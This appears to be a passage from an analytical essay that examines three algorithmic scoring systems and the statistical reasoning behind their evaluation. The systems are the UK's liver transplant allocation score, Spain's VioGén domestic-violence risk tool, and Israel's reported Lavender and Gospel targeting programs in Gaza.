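In the example, the prediction of survival without a transplant affects the ranking more. The patients' expected survival over five years differs by about 1.3 years without a transplant, but only about 0.3 years with one. In *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, Narayanan, Wang and colleagues report the same pattern in real patients. About 85% of recipients survive five years, so nearly every group can expect to live about 4.5 of the five years after a transplant. Because the score subtracts expected survival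 without a transplant from a figure that hardly varies, it mostly ranks patients by how soon they would die without one, which is a measure of need rather than the benefit it is supposed to measure.

There is a reasonable defence of putting the older patient first. The score compares a transplant now with no transplant ever, but other donors will come. If a second liver is certain to arrive in a year for whoever is still alive, the two patients have an expected 61.8 years of life between them when the older gets the first liver, and 62.9 when the younger does. The totals are almost equal, but the chance that someone dies waiting is 18% if the older patient goes first and 39% if the younger does. This defence only works if the second liver reaches the younger patient. If another sick 62-year-old joins the list every few months, the younger patient may keep coming second until she is too ill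 for surgery.

### The evidence on age

A patient group pointed out the problem in 2015, three years before the scheme began. Narayanan and colleagues quote its submission, in which the group warned that capping survival at five years would underestimate what younger patients gain, and that long waits would harm their prospects of a career and a family. The designers used five-year survival as a proxy for the years of life a transplant adds because they could readily get data for that period but not for a longer one.

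In November 2023 the Financial Times reported on Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis and other genetic conditions. Narayanan and colleagues write that she found out by accident that the score existed. Her liver doctors knew little about it, and when she asked the National Health Service (NHS) to explain, staff repeatedly told her that she wouldn't understand. She eventually found a web app, built by the surgeon Ewen Harrison and his team, that calculates the score, and used it to see how much her age counted against her. Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the newspaper that patients under 45, "no matter how ill", could not score high enough for priority.

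The best test of that claim is a modelling study by Attia, Webb and colleagues in *The Lancet Healthy Longevity* (2024). Seven patient charities cite it in PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), their joint submission to the official review of the scheme. The study found that the score predicts more benefit for older patients, including some who aren't ill enough to qualify for the list, than for many younger patients with very severe disease. This finding is weaker than Trivedi's claim because it covers only "many" younger patients, but it is still hard to reconcile with a scheme meant to add years of life. The study also reports that death rates became equal across age groups after the scheme started, which suggests that older patients had been at a disadvantage before.

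BBC News found that younger patients were waiting 156 days longer on average than patients over 60. Any rule that puts the sickest first would produce some difference. A longer wait can do serious harm even if it doesn't lead to death. A patient who received a liver at 27 told the charities that after a couple of years on the list, life "just wasn't worth living".

NHS Blood and Transplant replied to the BBC that difficult decisions have to be made and that the system is saving lives. But the critics are complaining about who bears the risk, and a scheme can reduce deaths overall while treating one group badly.

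### Patients with liver cancer

The score went wrong for people with liver cancer because it used separate models for patients with and without the disease. If everything else about a patient stayed the same, adding cancer to the record increased their predicted survival without a transplant. Attia, Rowe and colleagues (2023) drew attention to this in *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, a letter to *The Lancet*.

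If the ordinary model predicts that a patient will live 2.5 of the next five years without a transplant and 4.5 with one, the patient's score is 2.0. If the cancer model predicts 3.5 years without a transplant, a cancer diagnosis cuts that score to 1.0. In the scheme's first three years, excluding the months when it was suspended because of Covid-19, patients with cancer rarely received livers through the score.

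Narayanan and colleagues suggest that the cancer patients in the data may have been younger or healthier in other ways. If so, each model could describe its own group well, but comparing scores between the groups would still be wrong. Nobody could see this problem by reading the weights. It appeared only when someone ran the same imaginary patient through both models. *Survival benefit from liver transplantation for patients with and without hepatocellular carcinoma* avoids it by using a single model for both groups.

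A reader's comment under Narayanan and colleagues' essay summarises a defence by Raj and colleagues in *The Lancet*. They argued that young people with cancer often have more stable livers and do badly after an early transplant because the cancer comes back. This might justify a lower priority for some of them, but it doesn't explain why a tumour would lengthen anyone's life.

NHS Blood and Transplant updated the models' estimates in October 2022. In April 2025, PSC Support and the other charities were still asking whether the change had worked for cancer patients. In May 2023, officials set the weight for whether a patient was in hospital to zero, although the data showed a statistically significant effect. The weights therefore depend partly on judgement, and a committee can overrule data it distrusts.

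### Deaths on the waiting list

The scheme's strongest support comes from what happened to patients in the year after they joined the list. These figures combine the yearly counts in the ninety-month review:

| Joined the list | Patients | Died or became too ill within a year | Received a transplant within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2014 – March 2017 | 2,808 | 10.9% | 67.4% |
| March 2018 – March 2020 | 1,964 | 7.1% | 71.7% |
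| March 2020 – March 2021 | 825 | 11.5% | 61.5% |
| March 2021 – September 2024 | 3,449 | 8.7% | 60.3% |

Deaths on the waiting list and removals from it fell sharply at first, rose during the pandemic and then settled below their old level, even though a smaller share of patients now gets a transplant within a year. If the rate from before 2018 had continued, about 150 more of the 6,238 patients who joined the list under the scheme would have died or become too ill for a transplant. One-year survival after a transplant didn't change significantly. Allen and colleagues also conclude that in its first two years the scheme reduced deaths on the list without worsening survival after surgery.

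It is uncertain how much of this is due to the score. The same reform moved livers from regional to national sharing, which by itself would help very sick patients in areas that had been short of donors. Narayanan and colleagues suspect the gain came from national sharing, a better estimate of need, or both. Comparing the score with a simple measure of need on the same national list would settle the question, but the before-and-after figures can't.

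The figures also don't show whether the scheme has met its other aim. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* says the organisation expected more years of life from the available livers as well as fewer deaths on the list. A death at 25 counts the same as a death at 65, so the number of deaths could fall even if the number of years gained also fell.

### What a score should maximise

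The British Liver Trust describes three goals that the NHS considered. Need gives priority to the patient most likely to die without a transplant. Utility gives priority to the patient who will live longest with the new liver, and benefit gives priority to the patient whose life the transplant will extend the most. In the example, the 62-year-old comes first under need and the 30-year-old comes first under utility. Either one can come first under benefit, depending on the limit.

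*The evolution of the liver transplant candidate* describes a simulation that compared all three approaches with the old system. Ranking patients by benefit reduced deaths on the waiting list and produced the most years of life. Most countries rank by need, which is easier to predict. Eurotransplant, which shares organs among several European countries, has used the Model for End-stage Liver Disease since 2006. *Estimating conditional survival benefit for the allocation of scarce resources* explains that the model's score is based on three routine blood measurements and does not account for what happens after the transplant.

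Better statistics can't settle the choice between these goals, and the score leaves out other considerations. Younger patients were often born with liver disease or developed it as children, whereas drinking causes some of the disease in older people. Trivedi said his patients found the bias especially unfair for that reason. But no committee wants to decide how many points to deduct for a history of drinking. Narayanan and colleagues argue that automation therefore favours whatever is easy to count. They don't necessarily object to maximising years of life, but think the public should decide on it openly. The charities want the score to include quality of life, but systems that count years of good health tend to give disabled people lower priority.

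The official review produced a draft in September 2025. The draft recommended a score based on need, with measures of quality of life and more clinical detail, and said that age should not count as an unadjusted variable. PSC Support's *NLOS* responds to the draft on behalf of people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a bile-duct disease that often begins in early adulthood.

A score based on need would openly do much of what the five-year score already does. It would be easier to explain, but like the five-year score, it wouldn't count the decades that a young patient could gain. Removing age from the model would stop youth from raising a patient's predicted chance of surviving the wait. A young patient would then rank about level with an older patient who had the same test results. The 30-year-old in the example would still come second if her tests showed a lower risk of death, unless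 her quality of life was bad enough to make up the difference.

### Contesting a published formula

The score is calculated by subtraction, and NHS Blood and Transplant publishes its allocation policy. In principle that makes the score far easier to challenge than a surgeon's private opinion, but Meredith's challenge failed. Her hospital could have corrected a wrong blood result, but she objected that correct results produced a low score, and no official had the power to change that. Doctors can refuse a liver on a patient's behalf, but they can't raise the patient's score, and the scheme had no appeals process.

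A patient who knows the formula still can't work out her rank, because her score changes with each donor and her rank depends on hundreds of strangers whose records she can't see. The list of inputs doesn't reveal much either. The five-year limit on what the model predicts matters more than whether age is an input, but official explanations gave prominence to the 28 characteristics, and someone checking those for unfairness would naturally look for age.

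PSC Support complains that changes officials had agreed to were still not made after more than five years, and asks for computer systems that can keep up. Changes can also be made carelessly. In September 2019, an untested change to the liver scheme was inadvertently released with updates for kidneys and pancreases, and for eight days it affected how many patients appeared in the ranking.

The draft review recommended an appeals process and a calculator that would let people work out their own scores. PSC Support considers the calculator a precondition for appeals, since patients can't argue with a number they have never seen. Appeals over livers also raise an unusual problem, because the person who would lose out if one succeeded takes no part in it and may never know it happened. Exceptions therefore need published criteria too, and the draft proposed standard extra points for certain diagnoses.

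Abolishing the score would not return the decision to a neutral party. Narayanan and colleagues accept that a health service needs a principled way to choose among patients who all have a good claim, often within hours, and that doctors once made these choices with little formal reasoning or accountability. The reader who commented on their essay adds that the previous UK rule was also a statistical formula, and that calling a Cox regression "AI" is a kind of snake oil. Outsiders can test a written rule, whatever it is called. Harrison's team could test the score with imaginary patients, which is much harder with the unwritten habits of seven transplant centres.

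Doctors' discretion has also protected some of the people the score disadvantages. Transplant centres still choose who receives livers from donors whose hearts have stopped, and PSC Support calls this a lifeline for some of its patients. It supports a new national score, but wants centres to keep making that choice until the new score has proved fair in practice.

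## Police risk scores for domestic violence in Spain

British liver patients can read the formula that ranks them, but Spain's interior ministry has refused to open its risk-scoring system, VioGén, to an outside audit. Researchers and the women who report violent partners therefore have to judge it by its questions, rules and results. Police protection is scarce, and a woman's risk level largely determines how much of an officer's time she gets. In 2024 a Civil Guard commander in Seville told The New York Times that about 20 new cases arrived every day, and a police union said that in some places one officer was responsible for more than 100 victims.

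### From an interview to a risk level

The Ministerio del Interior's *Instrucción 1/2025, de la Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad* (2025) sets out the current rules, issued for a new version of the system, VioGén 2. An officer fills in the form, never the victim. The questions on the form that The New York Times described include ones about the man's use of drugs or alcohol, whether the violence or threats have escalated in the last six months, and whether the woman has told him she wants to leave. The officer answers yes, no or "don't know", and should check the woman's account against witnesses, documents and what the man says. Police must complete a first assessment before she leaves the station, and they have up to 72 hours to improve it.

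The software then assigns one of four risk levels. An officer who has noticed something the form doesn't cover may raise the level but not lower it. The system doesn't use machine learning, so its criteria and cut-off points stay the same however many cases police enter.

At each level, police must add measures to those required at the levels below. The table lists the main added measures, with the number of active cases on 31 October 2026 as reported by Elia (2026) in *VioGén vigila 107.000 casos y arrastra fallos de protección*.

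| Level | Active cases | What police add at this level | Next assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 89,541 | Emergency numbers, safety advice, visits or phone calls | Within 60 days if a court order is in force, otherwise 90 |
| Medium | 16,405 | Occasional checks at her home, workplace and children's school, and an escort to court if there may be a risk | Within 30 days |
| High | 1,026 | Frequent checks on the man's movements, and a request to prosecutors for an electronic tracking device | Within 7 days |
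| Extreme | 20 | Permanent protection in person, and intensive monitoring of the man | Within 72 hours |

About five in six cases are therefore at a level that brings advice and occasional contact but no routine checks at the woman's home. Police can also stop following a low-risk case if no court order is in force, they have contacted the woman at least once, and they see no sign that another attack is likely.

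A low risk level can also influence people outside the police. In 2016 Stefany González Escarraman reported that her husband had punched and choked her, and VioGén rated her case "negligible risk", a level that then existed below "low". A judge refused her a restraining order, citing the rating and her husband's lack of a criminal record. About a month later, her husband stabbed her to death. In 2020 her family won a verdict against the state for misjudging the risk and giving her too little protection. Lobna Hemid did get a restraining order, but her husband largely ignored it. Her brother-in-law says that when he asked her public lawyer for help, the lawyer replied that the police "won't do anything, it has a low risk score".

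VioGén has a separate warning, "special relevance", for cases with signs of very serious or lethal violence. The warning comes with a recommendation that the court order an expert forensic evaluation, and police must ask prosecutors for a tracking device even if the risk level is only medium. According to the Ministerio del Interior's *Sistema de seguimiento integral en los casos de Violencia de Género* (2025), this warning and a similar one for children at risk appear only in cases rated medium or above. A woman rated low gets neither unless the answers that signal the danger also raise her level. Elia counts 14,037 cases of special relevance in October 2026. If all of them were active, they made up four in five of the cases above "low", so the warning does little to show police which of those women are in the most danger.

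### What the form leaves out

An unanswered question usually adds nothing to a weighted total of yes-or-no answers. If VioGén treats "don't know" this way, a woman about whom the police know little will tend to look safer than she is. A police report on Hemid noted that she was tired and wanted to go home, and her neighbours told The New York Times that police had never interviewed them. Luz, a woman from a village in southern Spain, repeatedly received low ratings because fear and shame kept her from telling everything to the officers, some of whom she knew. After she worked with a specialist lawyer, her rating rose to extreme and police guarded her round the clock, though her partner hadn't necessarily become more dangerous.

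The police records used to build such a score can also mislead, because they include only the repeat attacks that police learn of. Martínez, García and colleagues ask whether women born outside Spain suffer fewer repeat attacks or just go back to the police less often. If they report less often, a score based on police records will underestimate their risk. The researchers found that between 2015 and 2021, killings after an earlier complaint were five times as common among foreign-born women as among women born in Spain. This comparison is indirect, since a group in which more women make a first complaint will also tend to have more killings after one. Still, it gives no reason to think that foreign-born women are safer. The researchers' remedy is the H scale, a part of the assessment aimed at homicide. Killings rarely go unrecorded, unlike beatings, but there are far fewer of them for designers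 to learn from.

### What the deaths can show

Of the 990 women killed by a partner or former partner between 2007 and the New York Times investigation in 2024, VioGén had assessed 247. Nobody had reported the other cases to the police, so no score could have helped those women. The ministry declined to disclose the ratings of the 247, so the newspaper used reports from a Spanish judicial agency, which gave ratings for 98 women who were later killed. Of those 98, 55 had been rated negligible or low risk.

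Eticas, an organisation that audits algorithms, offered the ministry a free and confidential internal audit in 2018. Nothing came of the offer, so Eticas examined the system as far as it could through interviews and public records, working with the Ana Bella Foundation, which supports survivors. *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén* gives the same 95% figure for how often officers keep the automatic level. It also reports that 80% of the women interviewed described problems with the system and that 35% of women knew their level. According to a press account in the AI Incident Database, only one in seven women who asked the police for protection in 2021 received it. The BBC reports that the audit identified 71 women killed between 2003 and 2021 who had reported abuse, and that those recorded in VioGén had ratings of "negligible" or "medium".

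Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGen System* concludes that the system rates women's risk too low, but Eticas had no access to the ministry's data and could not compare the women who died with the far larger number who had the same ratings and survived. The 95% figure is also weaker evidence of blind trust than it seems, because officers who thought about each case and agreed with the score could produce it too.

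The number of deaths among women rated low is hard to interpret because that group is so large. Suppose the score puts 85,000 women in the low group and 15,000 in the higher one. Without protection, 17 women in the low group (one in 5,000) and 30 in the higher group (one in 500) would die within a year. If police protect the higher group and prevent half of its deaths, 15 women die there, fewer than the 17 in the low group.

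The score has put women at ten times the risk into the higher group, and protecting them has saved 15 lives. A newspaper could still correctly report that most of the victims had been rated low, because 17 of the 32 women who die had a low rating. If police got better at protecting the higher group and prevented 27 of its 30 deaths, there would be 20 victims, 17 of them rated low. The low group's share of deaths would rise from 53% to 85% because fewer women in the higher group had died.

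A useless score would also put a high share of the deaths in the low group. If it assigned the same women to the two groups at random, about 40 would die in the low group. Protection would cut the deaths in the higher group from seven to three or four, so the low group would have about 92% of the deaths, compared with the 85% that a very good system could produce.

The real figures suggest that VioGén does better than chance. In 2024, 83% of active cases were rated negligible or low, compared with 56% of the 98 women who died. If the active cases are a fair comparison, women rated medium or above died at 3.8 times the rate of the others. They may not be, because police reassess women over time and many ratings fall. If only 70% of all women in active cases had started with a negligible or low rating, the ratio would be 1.8. Any protection that higher-rated women received would also lower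 the ratio, making the score look worse than it is.

Even if the ranking is better than chance, police using these questions could still miss women who need protection. In the example, giving the whole low group the same protection as the higher group would prevent eight or nine deaths, or one for every 10,000 women protected, compared with one for every 1,000 in the higher group. But if police could use better questions to find 5,000 women in the low group who accounted for ten of its 17 deaths, protecting them would prevent five deaths, or one for every 1,000 women, the same rate as in the higher group.

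### The comparison that is missing

To find out whether the score improves on police judgement, researchers would need the score, the officer's own rating and a record of any later violence for each woman. Ujué Agudo, a Spanish researcher who studies how AI influences human decisions, suggests that people state their own decision before seeing the machine's. This is meant to stop them from merely approving its output, but it would also give the ministry the officers' unaided ratings. Researchers could then check whether the score or the officers more often identified the women who suffered further violence.

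Measuring the effect of protection requires another comparison, between women whose totals fall just below the cut-off for "medium" and those just above it. The two groups have given nearly the same answers, but only the women above the cut-off get the checks at home and at work. If violence is clearly less common just above the cut-off, the protection probably works. The ministry had recorded more than 7.1 million assessments by early 2025, which should be plenty for a study of repeat attacks, though perhaps not of killings. Researchers would also want hospital records, because women who see the police more often have more chances to report an attack.

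Similar research exists outside Spain. *Criminal Charges, Risk Assessment, and Violent Recidivism in Cases of Domestic Abuse* uses detailed administrative records to estimate how charging the aggressor and protecting the victim after a formal risk assessment each affect repeat violence. The researchers compare treated and untreated cases, giving more weight to untreated cases that resemble the treated ones. They find that pressing charges substantially reduces repeat violence. A similar study in Spain would have to separate the effect of VioGén's risk levels from the effects of arrests, charges and restraining orders.

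### The government's case

The ministry calls it an "incontestable fact" that VioGén has helped reduce violence against women. It points to the fall in repeat attacks since 2007 and the tiny share of assessed women killed by partners. Juan José López Ossorio, a psychologist at the ministry who helped create the system, says that Spain would have more killings without it.

Patrols and follow-up calls may well have contributed to the fall, but the rate could also drop because different women are reporting. Suppose 100 women report severe violence and 40 of them are attacked again. If 200 women with milder cases then begin to report as well, and ten of them are attacked again, the rate drops from 40% to 17%, nearly as far as the official figure, without anyone being safer. The small share of killings is even weaker evidence, because killings would probably be rare among so many women under almost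 any system.

The argument that police judgement alone was worse is plausible too. Antonio Pueyo, the psychologist who joined the project, gives the example of a young, inexperienced officer who sees a woman late at night after an attack. A checklist gives the officer questions they might not have thought to ask. In a paper on VioGén, González-Álvarez et al. cite a meta-analysis of risk tools for partner violence that found an average AUC of 0.657, with the best results from tools that calculate risk by a fixed formula. That average is only slightly better than the first Epic Sepsis Model's 0.63 at Michigan, and the meta-analysis didn't compare VioGén with Spanish officers working without it.

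Much of the technical evidence comes from people close to the system. López Ossorio also co-wrote the ministry's book on the forms, *La valoración policial del riesgo de violencia contra la mujer pareja*, with José Luis González Álvarez and Marina Muñoz Rivas. Insiders know the data best, and their involvement doesn't make their results wrong, but outsiders can't check those results because the ministry keeps the algorithm and the records private. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* describes the system's performance as reasonable and reports that, apart from the far right, nobody thinks things would be better without it. Being better than nothing is a low standard for a system that helps decide who gets police protection, and a better questionnaire or more officers might save more lives.

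### VioGén 2

The New York Times' *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025) reports that the government announced an overhaul in January 2025, after questions about the system's effectiveness. The new software had been in use since October 2024, and the new protocol took effect in the summer of 2025 (Ministerio de Política Territorial y Memoria Democrática, 2025). El Español's *A Tulia debían llamarla cada 30 días con VioGén por su seguridad* (2026) reports that VioGén 2 connects 11 judicial and prison databases and alerts police to men who have abused earlier partners. That should help police learn facts a victim doesn't know or is afraid to mention. Police must also tell each woman her risk level and the main reasons for it, which answers one of Eticas' complaints.

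The protocol abolished the "negligible" level because some women who had received it later suffered serious attacks. Most of them would now presumably be rated "low", which the ministry defines as the risk of an average woman among those who have reported violence. The new label is less misleading, but it doesn't by itself bring more protection. The overhaul moved few women into the levels that bring regular checks. The bottom of the scale held 83% of active cases in 2024, 85% in October 2025 and 84% a year later.

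In March 2026 Madrid's regional government called for a review of the risk questionnaires because three of the last four women killed in the region had been rated low risk (Comunidad de Madrid, 2026). Four deaths provide almost no evidence about how well the score works. In October 2025, 89% of the region's active cases were rated low, so a score that assigned levels at random in the same proportions would be expected to give about the same result. The region's request for a detailed study is still reasonable, because only a study could show whether the questionnaire had missed something about these women.

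The national figures also changed a lot within a few months. By mid-April 2026, partners or former partners had killed 16 women in Spain, seven of whom (44%) were already in VioGén. El Español contrasted this share with 26% in 2023. If the true share were a quarter, seven or more out of 16 would happen by chance about 8% of the time. By 23 November, according to Elia, the year's total was 47, and 13 of those women (28%) had made earlier complaints. That share is close to the long-run figure, so the deaths don't show whether VioGén 2 has made women safer or less safe.

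Eight of those 13 women had restraining orders in force when they died. A higher risk level doesn't always prevent a killing either. In April, Tulia, a 64-year-old woman in Córdoba, reported that her former husband, who lived one floor above her, had come into her home with a hammer and threatened her. Police rated her risk as medium, and a judge ordered him to stay 500 metres away. She declined a police escort to the court hearing that Monday. He killed her on the landing outside her flat an hour before the hearing began. Neither the prosecutor nor her lawyer had asked the judge to detain him.

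## Israel's Lavender database in Gaza

According to Israeli intelligence officers, a high rating from a program called Lavender could put a man in Gaza on a list for bombing. Most of what outsiders know about Lavender comes from *'Lavender'* (2024), an investigation by +972 Magazine and its sister publication Local Call. Six intelligence officers described how they had used AI to find targets in the war that followed 7 October 2023, when Hamas-led gunmen killed around 1,200 people in Israel. The Guardian also covered the story, but its report isn't separate confirmation because, according to Fortune, +972 had shared the officers' accounts with the newspaper. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, points out that nobody can fully check such claims unless the military opens its systems to outsiders.

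### People and buildings

The Israeli military also uses a system called the Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew. The Gospel helps create target profiles of fixed sites such as buildings, while Lavender does so for people (Sylvia, 2025).

There is less dispute about the Gospel because the military has promoted it. *'A mass assassination factory'*, published by +972 Magazine in November 2023, quotes a military spokesperson as saying that the system could "produce targets at a fast pace". Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, had told an Israeli newspaper that a target-finding machine generated 100 new targets a day during the fighting of 2021, whereas staff used to create about 50 a year in Gaza. Officers also told the magazine that the Gospel recommended attacks on homes where suspected militants lived. A house could therefore become a target because of one resident, so the division between targeting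 people and targeting buildings was not complete.

By 10 November 2023 the military had attacked 15,000 targets in 35 days, or about 430 a day. In the 2014 war it attacked at most 6,231 in 51 days, about 120 a day. These official totals cover every kind of target and don't show how many came from either system.

### What the officers described

VioGén's designers set its weights themselves, but Lavender reportedly learned from examples. Developers gave it information about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, another armed group. The program learned what those people had in common, looked for the same characteristics among most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents, and gave almost everyone a rating from 1 to 100. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, doesn't mention Lavender but gives examples of what such a program could look for, including being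 in a WhatsApp group with a known militant and changing phones every few months. One officer objected that in wartime Palestinians change phones all the time.

Someone then had to set the rating above which a person became a potential target. Four of the officers said that Lavender marked some 37,000 people, most of them junior. At first, staff used the list only as an aid. About two weeks into the war, they checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. The army then approved general use of the list, and officers no longer had to look at the intelligence behind a name.

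A senior officer whom the magazine calls B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each name and handled dozens a day. He checked only that the target was a man, usually by listening to the target's voice, because the groups' armed wings have no women. Another program, "Where's Daddy?", sent an alert when a target entered his family's home, and the air force could then bomb the house.

The officers' accounts conflict on timing. One officer, E., said the army bombed junior militants on a large scale only in the first week or two and then stopped, mainly to save bombs. If that is right, most of those strikes came before the army approved general use of the list. Another officer said the army did not begin tracking everyone Lavender had marked until a few weeks into the war. The officers may have served in different units or misremembered dates, but either way their testimony is not enough to establish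 how many strikes began with Lavender.

### The military's denial

The Israel Defense Forces, or IDF (2024), call it "completely false" that these tools select targets autonomously or that the military uses them to strike targets unlawfully. They repeated this in an October 2026 update. That denial doesn't fully answer the officers, who described people approving names within seconds rather than software acting alone. Other parts of the official account contradict them directly:

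| Question | Officers' testimony to +972 | Official statements |
|---|---|---|
| What is Lavender? | A program that rates people by how likely they are to be militants | A database that cross-references existing intelligence |
| What does a listing mean? | In effect an order, from about two weeks into the war | Never enough by itself to identify a target |
| Who checks the name? | An officer, for about 20 seconds | An analyst, independently, with approval from an intelligence officer |
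| How does the army weigh civilian deaths? | By a fixed limit for all junior militants | By a separate assessment for each strike |

In its reply to the Guardian, the IDF also said that it had no AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". This is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture by the head of Unit 8200's AI centre, of which +972 obtained footage and slides. He described a system that detected "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants, and said that his staff ranked the results and set a threshold. He was describing the 2021 fighting and, as far as the magazine reports, didn't name Lavender. The military might have stopped using the system or might not count it as AI, but it had evidently built something close to what the officers described.

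*Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024) reports a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials. These interviews support part of each account. Sixteen people described Lavender as one of several databases that listed suspected militants' phone numbers and addresses, which fits the military's description. Three officers said that some units treated anyone listed in Lavender as a confirmed militant. The military replied that this was never its policy and that superiors would have overruled any analyst who relied on Lavender alone. Officers in other units confirmed a man as a militant only after overhearing him talk about his role in Hamas's armed wing.

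At least eight officers told the newspaper that the amount of checking varied from unit to unit. I find this the most plausible explanation for the conflicting accounts, since the IDF mostly describes what its rules require and the officers describe what they did. The military could settle much of the dispute with its own records, but its statement doesn't include an error rate, the number of people listed or how often analysts rejected a name.

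### Ten per cent of 37,000

The check by hand shows what the officers meant by 90% accuracy. Staff sampled people whom Lavender had already selected, so the figure is a positive predictive value rather than a sensitivity. Applied to the whole list, it gives

37,000 × 0.10 = 3,700 people with no affiliation to Hamas.

That is fewer than two in every 1,000 of the Gazans who were not militants, but there were more than two million of them.

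A sample of several hundred is large enough to give a rough estimate. If staff checked 300 names and found 10% were mistakes, sampling error alone would leave the true rate between about 7% and 13%, or between 2,400 and 5,000 people. It is less certain that the sample resembled the final list. B. said the number of people marked "changed all the time" with the threshold, and that the army attacked at a lower threshold on days without enough targets. People just above a lowered threshold have fewer suspicious characteristics, so more of them are likely to be mistakes. Suppose the list checked had 20,000 people and a 10% error rate, and a lower threshold then added 17,000 people, 30% of them mistakes. The full list would contain 2,000 + 5,100 = 7,100 mistakes, an error rate of 19% rather than the 10% officers would still be citing.

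Israel's own estimate of Hamas's size also casts doubt on the 10% figure. *'A mass assassination factory'* reports that estimate as about 30,000 members in Gaza. Even if Lavender had found all of them, about 7,000 of the 37,000 people on its list would not have been Hamas members. Some presumably belonged to Islamic Jihad, which the program was also meant to identify. The others were mistakes, unless the army was using a broader definition of membership.

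The 3,700 figure is not a count of deaths, and nobody can calculate from the error rate how many civilians died because of Lavender. The army didn't bomb everyone on the list, and some of the people wrongly marked may have been harder to find at home than others.

### Who counts as a militant

The sample measured affiliation with Hamas, which did not necessarily mean fighting for it, because Hamas also governed Gaza and had a police force, civil defence workers and ministries. The IDF accepts that the law allows it to target members of an organised armed group, such as Hamas's military wing, and people who take a direct part in hostilities. A clerk in a Hamas-run ministry would not normally fall into either category.

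In a sample of 300, a 90% success rate means that 270 people had some affiliation. If 60 of the 270 were police officers or civil defence workers who took no part in the fighting, 90 of the 300 would be mistakes under the narrower definition. The error rate would be 30% instead of 10%, and the number of mistakes on the full list would be 11,100 instead of 3,700, even though the program and its ratings would be the same.

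The same problem affects training. A person who had worked with the data science team told +972 that the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and trained the program partly on employees of the Internal Security Ministry and civil defence workers. A program trained this way learns to flag people who call and message like rescue workers. If the people checking its results use the same loose definition, they will count a flagged rescue worker as a correct result, and the measured error rate will stay low. A hospital that judged a sepsis alert by billing codes could make a similar mistake, though it would eventually see which patients had become ill. Kingsley reports that the Israeli military rarely tried to count the civilians killed, even when it reviewed a strike.

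Other errors came from the data. According to B., most of Lavender's mistakes happened because a militant had given his phone to a son, an older brother or some other man, which a check for a male voice can't catch. Six of Kingsley's sources also said that the military's databases sometimes held outdated information. The Lieber Institute's *Israel's Use of AI-DSS and Facial Recognition Technology*, by the legal researcher Emelie Andersin, adds that even a correct face match establishes only who someone is. The law protects fighters who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight, and a match can't show whether either is true.

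### The rules of attack

Better identification would not have saved most of the people in the bombed homes, because the army allowed officers to kill civilians along with a militant. One officer told +972 that the limit for each junior militant was 20 civilians, and another said 15. Suppose the army strikes *N* homes, *c* bystanders die in each, and a share *e* of the intended targets are themselves civilians. Then

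civilian deaths = N × (c + e)

An officer called A. gave the example of one Hamas member at home with ten civilians. If each strike kills ten civilians besides the target (*c* = 10) and one target in ten is misidentified (*e* = 0.1), the army kills an average of 10.1 civilians per strike. If it identified every target correctly and made the same number of strikes, it would kill 10 per strike, about 1% fewer. If it called off the mistaken strikes without replacing them, civilian deaths would fall by about 11%. Striking only when no more than five civilians were at home would cut them by at least half.

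Ten was A.'s illustration, not a measured average. By the United Nations' death toll for 11 November, fewer than one person died per target across all 15,000 targets, many of which were not occupied homes. If *c* were 1, perfect identification would cut civilian deaths by 9%, so accuracy prevents a larger share of those deaths when an army takes greater care over bystanders.

The permissive rules also came about two weeks before the military's general approval of Lavender's list, if the officers' account of that approval is right. Kingsley reports that at 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023 the military leadership authorized mid-ranking officers to risk up to 20 civilian lives in each strike, including strikes on the lowest-ranking fighters. In earlier wars in Gaza, officers could sometimes risk five and only rarely ten or more. The military acknowledged that its rules had changed but said they remained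 lawful, and it blamed Hamas for hiding fighters and tunnels among civilians.

Two attacks on Shaldan al-Najjar, a senior commander in Islamic Jihad, show how the loosened rules could increase civilian deaths even without a new list of targets. The military already knew who he was in 2014, when it phoned his neighbours and dropped a small warning projectile on his house, and everyone escaped. On 10 October 2023 it gave no warning before bombing the house where he was visiting relatives, and it killed him and 20 members of his family, the youngest two months old. Airwars' *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians* presents independent evidence of the wider effect. The group, which monitors civilian deaths in conflicts, documented 136 strikes that each killed at least 15 people in October 2023.

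David Omand, a former head of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, argued in The National's *Israel's AI targeting of Gaza criticised for potential analytical errors* (2024) that if things were going wrong, it was because people had set the wrong rules, not because the machines were malfunctioning. He is right about the number of civilian deaths allowed per strike, but the software also affects the number of strikes. When the army attacked only a few dozen senior men in their homes, staff could research each one. The army could not have applied the new rules to tens of thousands of junior men without a faster way to find them. A critic quoted by the NZ Herald said that a lower threshold for acceptable casualties combined with faster targeting produced a higher death count. The military told the Washington Post that its tools had, if anything, reduced harm to civilians. That could be true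 of each strike even if many more strikes raised the total.

The army could have spent much longer than 20 seconds checking each name. At that pace, one officer could get through 37,000 names in about 206 hours. If 200 officers had split the list and spent an hour on each name, each would have needed 185 hours, or about 15 days of 12-hour shifts. Kingsley reports that hundreds of intelligence officers were looking for targets. An hour might not have been enough to confirm that someone was a militant, but it would have allowed time to ask who was using the phone. One officer defended the short check by saying that a junior militant wasn't worth the time. B. trusted the statistics more than "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago". His comparison is fair to the program, but an hour's review by a second officer could also have restrained a grieving soldier.

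### Estimating who was at home

To apply any limit on civilian deaths, officers had to know how many people were in a building. Kingsley reports that early in the war they routinely used a model to estimate this. The military divided Gaza into 620 sectors and compared phone use in each with its level before the war to estimate what share of the residents had left. Officers then assumed that the same share had left a particular building in that sector.

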